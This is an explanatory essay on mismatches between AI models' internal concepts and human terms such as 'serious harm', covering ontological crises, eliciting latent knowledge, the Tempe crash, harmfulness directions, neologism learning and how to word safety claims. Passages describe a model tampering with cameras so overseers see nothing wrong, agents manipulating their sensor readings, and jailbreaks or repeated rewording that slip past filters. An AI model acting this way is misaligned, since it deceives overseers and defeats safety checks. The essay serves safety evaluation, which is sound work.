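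That reply is convincing where people have made the underlying choice and written it down. Berlin and Swanda's procedure nearly meets this condition, since a person approves each ruling, but that person works for the company and users cannot appeal. A developer could publish its ruling on the cracked wrist, with reasons, and let outsiders challenge it. Agreement among graders would then show whether they were following a decision someone had taken responsibility for.

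## When a model's concepts do not match the human term

A published ruling on the cracked wrist helps only if the grader can distinguish the injuries that the ruling separates. The distinctions a model uses to sort its inputs are its model ontology. This ontology may have no counterpart to "serious harm", or only one with a different boundary, and either case is an ontological mismatch.

### Three possible gaps

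A grader's verdicts can differ from people's for three reasons, and each has its own remedy:

| Gap | Example | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People disagree about the boundary | Half the raters call the cracked wrist serious | Careful raters split, whatever the model does | A ruling or a sharper definition |
| The model draws the boundary elsewhere | The model calls an injury serious after ten weeks, people after six | People agree, and the model ranks the cases much as they do | Move the cut-off |
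| The model has no such category | The model sorts injuries by the cost of treatment | People agree, but the model gives the same score to cases that they separate | Retrain the model or replace it |

Suppose a hospital trained a model to predict the cost of treatment, and someone uses its score to find serious harm. Two workers receive the same splint. One recovers in five weeks and the other never regains a full grip. Nearly everyone would call only the second injury serious, but the model gives both the same score, so no cut-off can separate them. Pairs like this are a good way to test whether a model lacks a category that people use. The tester picks two cases that people confidently distinguish but that are otherwise alike, and checks whether the model's scores differ.

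### Ontological crises

Researchers worried about missing categories well before today's language models existed. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) asks what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces its model of the world. Suppose programmers tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer refers to anything in its model of the world. The agent can't evaluate a plan until someone translates the goal into the new model's terms. De Blanc called this problem an ontological crisis.

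The proposed solution is to map the new ontology back to the old one. If *U* gives the value of each old state, and φ gives the old state that corresponds to each new one, the agent can value a new state *s* as *U*(φ(*s*)). With a good map, either ontology can be used to predict what happens in the other. For example, translating a new state into the old ontology, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give the same answer as predicting the effect directly in the new ontology.

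In a small test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns there are five squares. A program searched for the best way to map the new squares to the old ones, and it matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one. It split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old middle squares, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The agent therefore still values only the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

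The method works here because the two corridors are nearly the same and someone has listed the squares in each. Nobody can write down a language model's ontology that way. De Blanc conceded that the method was ad hoc and would take too much computation for large ontologies.

A goal could instead refer only to the agent's sensor readings, which remain defined when its ontology changes. De Blanc rejected this because the readings are a proxy for what people care about, and the agent might manipulate them. In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) addressed a similar problem in a report on eliciting latent knowledge. The report identified the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In one of its examples, quoted in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a model predicts what cameras will show. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show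 happy people regardless of what is happening. The model contains information about the tampering, but people who watch the predicted video won't see it.

Training a model on human answers may not make it report that information. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a forerunner of the report, describes two ways in which a model could answer a question such as "Is anyone hurt?" It could use its own ontology to work out what is happening, then translate the result into human terms. Or it could predict the video and work out what a person watching it would conclude. Both methods give the right answer whenever the video isn't misleading, so both fit ordinary training examples equally well. Predicting the viewer's conclusion may also be simpler to learn, because it needs no translation between ontologies.

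The same doubt applies to a grader that learns from raters' labels. If it has learned to predict what raters would say about a transcript, it will match them even on transcripts where they overlooked the harm. So for harms that people can't see in the transcript, high agreement with people is weaker evidence of the grader's accuracy than it seems.

### The Tempe crash

A fatal accident shows what a mismatch can do in an engineered system. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

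The car combined radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a camera. Its software labelled each object and used the label to predict where the object would go. It labelled Herzberg a "vehicle" 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and still more than 100 metres away. After that it did not consistently classify her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicycle, according to WLRN (2019), a public radio station in Florida. Each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path. It identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to brake safely.

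The NTSB found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The human term was clear in this case, since the investigators simply called Herzberg a pedestrian. The software also had a category for pedestrians, but its method of predicting movement did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The claim "this car brakes for pedestrians" could therefore have held in every test that used people at crosswalks and still have been false on that road.

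Besides the problem with the labels, police determined that the operator, whose job was to supervise the car, had been watching a television show. The case is also easier than a language model's in one respect, because engineers had chosen the car's categories and somebody who read the design could have noticed the omission.

Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, use a more general term, the "semantic gap". Fraunhofer IKS (2022), a German research institute, summarises it as the discrepancy between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. It lists three causes, all of which fit the Tempe crash fairly well. The first is that the environment is complex and unpredictable (for example, people cross roads wherever they like). The second is that the system is also complex and unpredictable (for example, its labels change from moment to moment). The third is that people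 have transferred decisions to the system, such as when to brake.

An ontological mismatch can remain even after engineers close the semantic gap. A specification may state the intended behaviour exactly, including that the car must brake for anyone on the road, but the model implementing it may still not recognise some of the people there.

### What researchers find inside language models

Several research groups have tested whether language models' internal representations match human categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with people on everyday nouns. The human data came from McCloskey and Glucksberg and from two studies by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, and covered 1,049 items in 34 categories such as birds and furniture. A model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers used a program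 to group the items by the similarity of their embeddings, then compared these groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.55 at their best layer.

The match was much worse within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the researchers checked whether the embedding of "robin" was closer to that of "bird" than the embedding of "penguin" was. For most models, the correlation between closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. BERT, an older model, reached 0.38. The layers that best separated the categories matched the typicality ratings less well than the input layer did.

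Typicality matters because it predicts where people hesitate, as with the bookends that some students called furniture. A model with roughly the right categories but a different ordering inside them might handle clear cases well and borderline ones badly. This evidence is indirect because the study measured embeddings, and a model whose embeddings don't reflect typicality may still correctly say that a robin is a typical bird. The researchers also couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, and "furniture" is a much easier concept than "harm".

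Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a representation of harmfulness itself in Llama and Qwen models. A model has an internal state, another long list of numbers, at every token it reads. The researchers recorded this state at the last token of the user's request and again at the end of the whole prompt, after some formatting markers. The models sometimes answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones. The researchers compared the states for these mistakes with the states for harmful requests that the models refused and harmless requests that they answered. At the end of the request, the state for a harmful request that a model answered was closer to those for the harmful requests it refused, and the state for a harmless request it refused was closer to those for the harmless requests it answered. At the end of the prompt,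 the states for mistakes were instead closer to those for requests that had received the same response.

Zhao and colleagues calculated a "harmfulness direction" by subtracting a model's average state for harmless requests from its average state for harmful ones. They obtained a "refusal direction" from refused and accepted requests. They report that the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 means that two directions are the same and 0 that they are unrelated.

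To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, the researchers followed a request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. When they added the harmfulness direction to the model's state for a harmless request, such as making a cake, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

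A model's refusal rate is a poor measure of what it internally classifies as harmful. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) suppressed the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal. In one of the Qwen models, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. *HARC* (2026) also reports that harmfulness and refusal are separable and proposes a training method that ties them together.

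So these models do have some counterpart to "harmful", though the researchers found it with requests that people had already sorted. Maruyama and Pace (2026), in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, show how such evidence can mislead. Using requests from seven categories of harm, they tested an open model, Olmo 3 7B, at 39 points in its training. At each point they measured how well a direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was already about 0.9 at the start, when the model had learned almost nothing, because the test was mostly picking up telltale words. When Maruyama and Pace had the test requests rewritten in different vocabulary, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores on the rewritten requests then rose during training, so the finished model probably does represent more than vocabulary.

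The seven directions never merged into one. The directions for violence and non-violent crime stayed close to the one for general harm, while the direction for privacy violations stayed furthest from it. A filter that uses a single signal for "harm" might therefore miss more privacy violations than violent requests. This was an exploratory study of one small model, but it gives a further reason to define and test several harms separately.

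### Learning a machine's concepts

A mismatch can also run the other way, when a model has a useful category that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such categories in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and never studied human games. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Search AlphaZero's internal states for directions that correspond to its plans.
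2. Keep the ones that help another AI agent choose better moves, which shows that they are teachable.
3. Discard the ones that contain nothing beyond what the internal states for human games already contain.
4. Turn the rest into chess puzzles for human experts.

Four top grandmasters tried the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions and then tried again. All four improved. In one position, most players would continue an attack by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen and regroups on the other side of the board.

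The experiment suggests that people can sometimes learn a machine's concepts. But world-class chess players may learn them far more easily than a safety team could, and with only four participants, some of the improvement may have come from practice. In chess, a concept is also worth learning if AlphaZero's plan based on it wins more games, but there is no comparable test of whether a model's concept of "serious harm" is better than the human one.

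*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should coin new words for model concepts that don't match human terms. If researchers find something in a model that resembles safety and call it "safety", they will tend to assume that it matches the human concept. A new name reminds them that it probably doesn't. The paper's method adds a word to a model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves as before unless someone uses the new word.

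They tried this with three words on Gemma, an open Google model. Gemma never complied when asked in ordinary English for answers of 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words, but it often did with a new word in place of "ensure". The second word stood for diversity. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it chose 5 or 7 so often that 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number, compared with 69% for ten random guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

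The third word stood for Gemma's own version of "good", and the researchers trained it on the answers that Gemma had scored highest and lowest. When they asked for extremely "good" answers in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average. It gave "extremely not good" answers an average of 3.2, and one of these was a refusal to provide a tiramisu recipe. The difference is small, but it shows how people might use a new word to find out what a model's category contains.

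Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues ran larger tests in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) and also asked the model what its new words meant. Across seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, the new words moved Gemma's behaviour 92% of the way from its usual level to that of the training examples. The researchers then replaced each new word with the model's description of it, a method they call plug-in evaluation. The long descriptions scored 83% on average, and the best one-word synonyms scored 39%.

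Gemma suggested a strange synonym, "lack", for a new word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to four. An ordinary English word can therefore affect a model in a way English speakers would not predict, and the effect can carry over to another model.

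A drafter can use plug-in evaluation to test a safety term such as "serious harm". This involves asking the grader to define the term, replacing the term in the policy with that definition, and having the grader judge the same cases again. If many verdicts change, the grader's stated definition doesn't describe how it applies the term. If they stay the same, people can read the definition and decide whether they agree with it.

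### Whether shared training data keeps the mismatch small

Language models learn mostly from human-written text, so one might expect their categories to stay close to human ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim describe a strong version of this view, "automatic convergence", the idea that any differences will eventually disappear as models get larger and train on more data.

Decent evidence supports this view. Shani and colleagues found that even Word2Vec and GloVe, older and simpler methods that learn which words occur near one another, matched human categories about as well as recent models did, so human categories must be fairly easy to learn from text. Shared text may not be necessary, since earlier research found human-like chess concepts in AlphaZero, which had only the rules and goal of chess in common with people.

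*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* offers a different reason for optimism. Events that people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences that people do understand. Someone with no concept of bacteria can still see that a person is ill. Likewise, a regulator with no word for what a model is doing may still recognise a blackout. But recognition can come too late to prevent the harm, and it fails if the model has corrupted the observations people rely on. The argument also assumes that people have trustworthy AI about as capable as the system they are worried about.

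Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reject the idea that models' concepts will automatically converge with human ones. They expect that tiny, meaningless changes to a prompt will continue to alter some answers drastically, and that models which surpass people will form concepts that people don't have. Shani and colleagues' results also count against the idea that larger models simply match human categories better. A version of BERT with 340 million parameters scored 0.60 on human categories, as high as or higher than models a hundred times larger.

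People have also written much more about blindness and broken necks than about whether an agent that quietly changes someone's pension settings has seriously harmed them. Cases that reveal a term's open texture are missing from human text because nobody has met them yet. Developers also train models further by rewarding success on tasks, which may favour distinctions that help with the task whether or not people draw them. Training on human text therefore probably keeps a model's use of a term close to people's use in core cases, but gives much less assurance in the penumbra.

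### How a score of 96% can fall to 85%

A model that goes wrong mainly in the penumbra can look reliable for as long as borderline cases are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier for serious harm matches the human majority on 98% of clear cases and 65% of borderline ones. If 6% of cases are borderline, its overall score is

0.94 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.65 ≈ 96%.

If the share of borderline cases rises to 40%, the score is

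0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 85%,

although nothing in the classifier has changed. The mismatches per 1,000 cases show where the fall comes from:

| Borderline cases | Mismatches on clear cases | Mismatches on borderline cases | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 19 | 21 | 96% |
| 20% | 16 | 70 | 91% |
| 40% | 12 | 140 | 85% |

New capabilities can raise the share in this way. A chatbot that only answers questions mostly causes familiar kinds of harm, such as wrong medical advice. Once it can also send messages and move money, people have to judge events with few precedents.

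Optimisation can also raise the share of borderline cases. If a developer trains a model to avoid whatever the classifier flags, the clearly harmful outputs disappear first and the doubtful ones remain. Users who want a harmful answer can also keep rewording a request until it passes. Suppose the classifier misses 35% of the borderline requests that most people would call harmful. If the results for each rewording are independent, someone who tries five versions has an 88% chance (1 − 0.65⁵) of getting at least one through.

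Most of the decline in the classifier's score in this example comes from disagreement among people, so a better model wouldn't prevent it. Suppose a single human rater matches the majority on 99% of clear cases and 70% of borderline ones. That person's score falls from 97% to 87%, almost as much as the classifier's.

A missing category does more damage for its size. Suppose the classifier can't distinguish 5% of the cases from harmless ones, and agrees with people on only a tenth of them. If another 40% of cases are borderline and 55% are clear, the overall score drops to 80%. People agree with each other about the 5%, so the classifier's mismatches there are mistakes, and they may all concern the same kind of victim.

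### Wording a safety claim

"The filter detects serious harm with 96% accuracy" would be a poor claim for a safety case. It doesn't define serious harm, and readers can't tell how many of the test cases were difficult or whether the figure will still hold next year. A better version, again with invented figures, might read:

1. **Term.** "Serious harm" has the meaning given in version 3 of the company's policy. It covers physical and mental injury but not financial loss or violations of privacy.
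2. **Cases tested.** The test used 1,000 clear and 200 borderline conversations in English from a medical chatbot, collected in March 2026. A case counts as borderline if at least two of ten raters disagreed with the majority.
3. **Human agreement.** Individual raters matched the majority on 99% of clear cases and 70% of borderline ones.
4. **Result.** The filter matched the majority on 98% of clear cases and 65% of borderline ones (95% confidence interval 58% to 72%).
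5. **Range of validity.** The filter will match the majority on at least 94% of conversations as long as no more than 10% are borderline. The claim doesn't cover other languages, images or actions by agents. It lapses if the company changes the filter, the policy or the chatbot's abilities.

The 10% limit follows from the test results. If *b* is the share of borderline cases and the filter matches people on only 58% of them, the low end of the interval, its overall score is

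0.98 × (1 − *b*) + 0.58 × *b* = 0.98 − 0.40*b*,

which stays at or above 94% as long as *b* is no more than 10%. This treats the 98% as exact, so a cautious company would set the limit a little lower.

The company then has to check that it is still within the limit. It could have ten people rate 300 randomly chosen conversations every month. Because a sample this size is imprecise, the company can be reasonably confident that the true share of borderline cases is below 10% only if it finds about 21 or fewer. If it finds more, it needs a larger sample or a new test of the filter. The safety case should also state what happens once the claim lapses, for example that people review the doubtful conversations or the company turns off the new feature.

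A monthly count of borderline cases won't reveal a missing category, because raters may agree on the cases that the filter gets wrong. The company should also compare the filter's verdicts with the raters' on the clear cases and look for mistakes with something in common. It can add pairs of cases that differ in one important respect, like the two workers with the same splint, but it can still test only for distinctions that somebody has thought of.

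A company could abuse this format by excluding every difficult use from the range of validity. The claim should therefore state how much of the product's actual use falls outside the range. If the range excludes Spanish and 30% of the chatbot's conversations are in Spanish, the company has no evidence about how its filter performs in those conversations.
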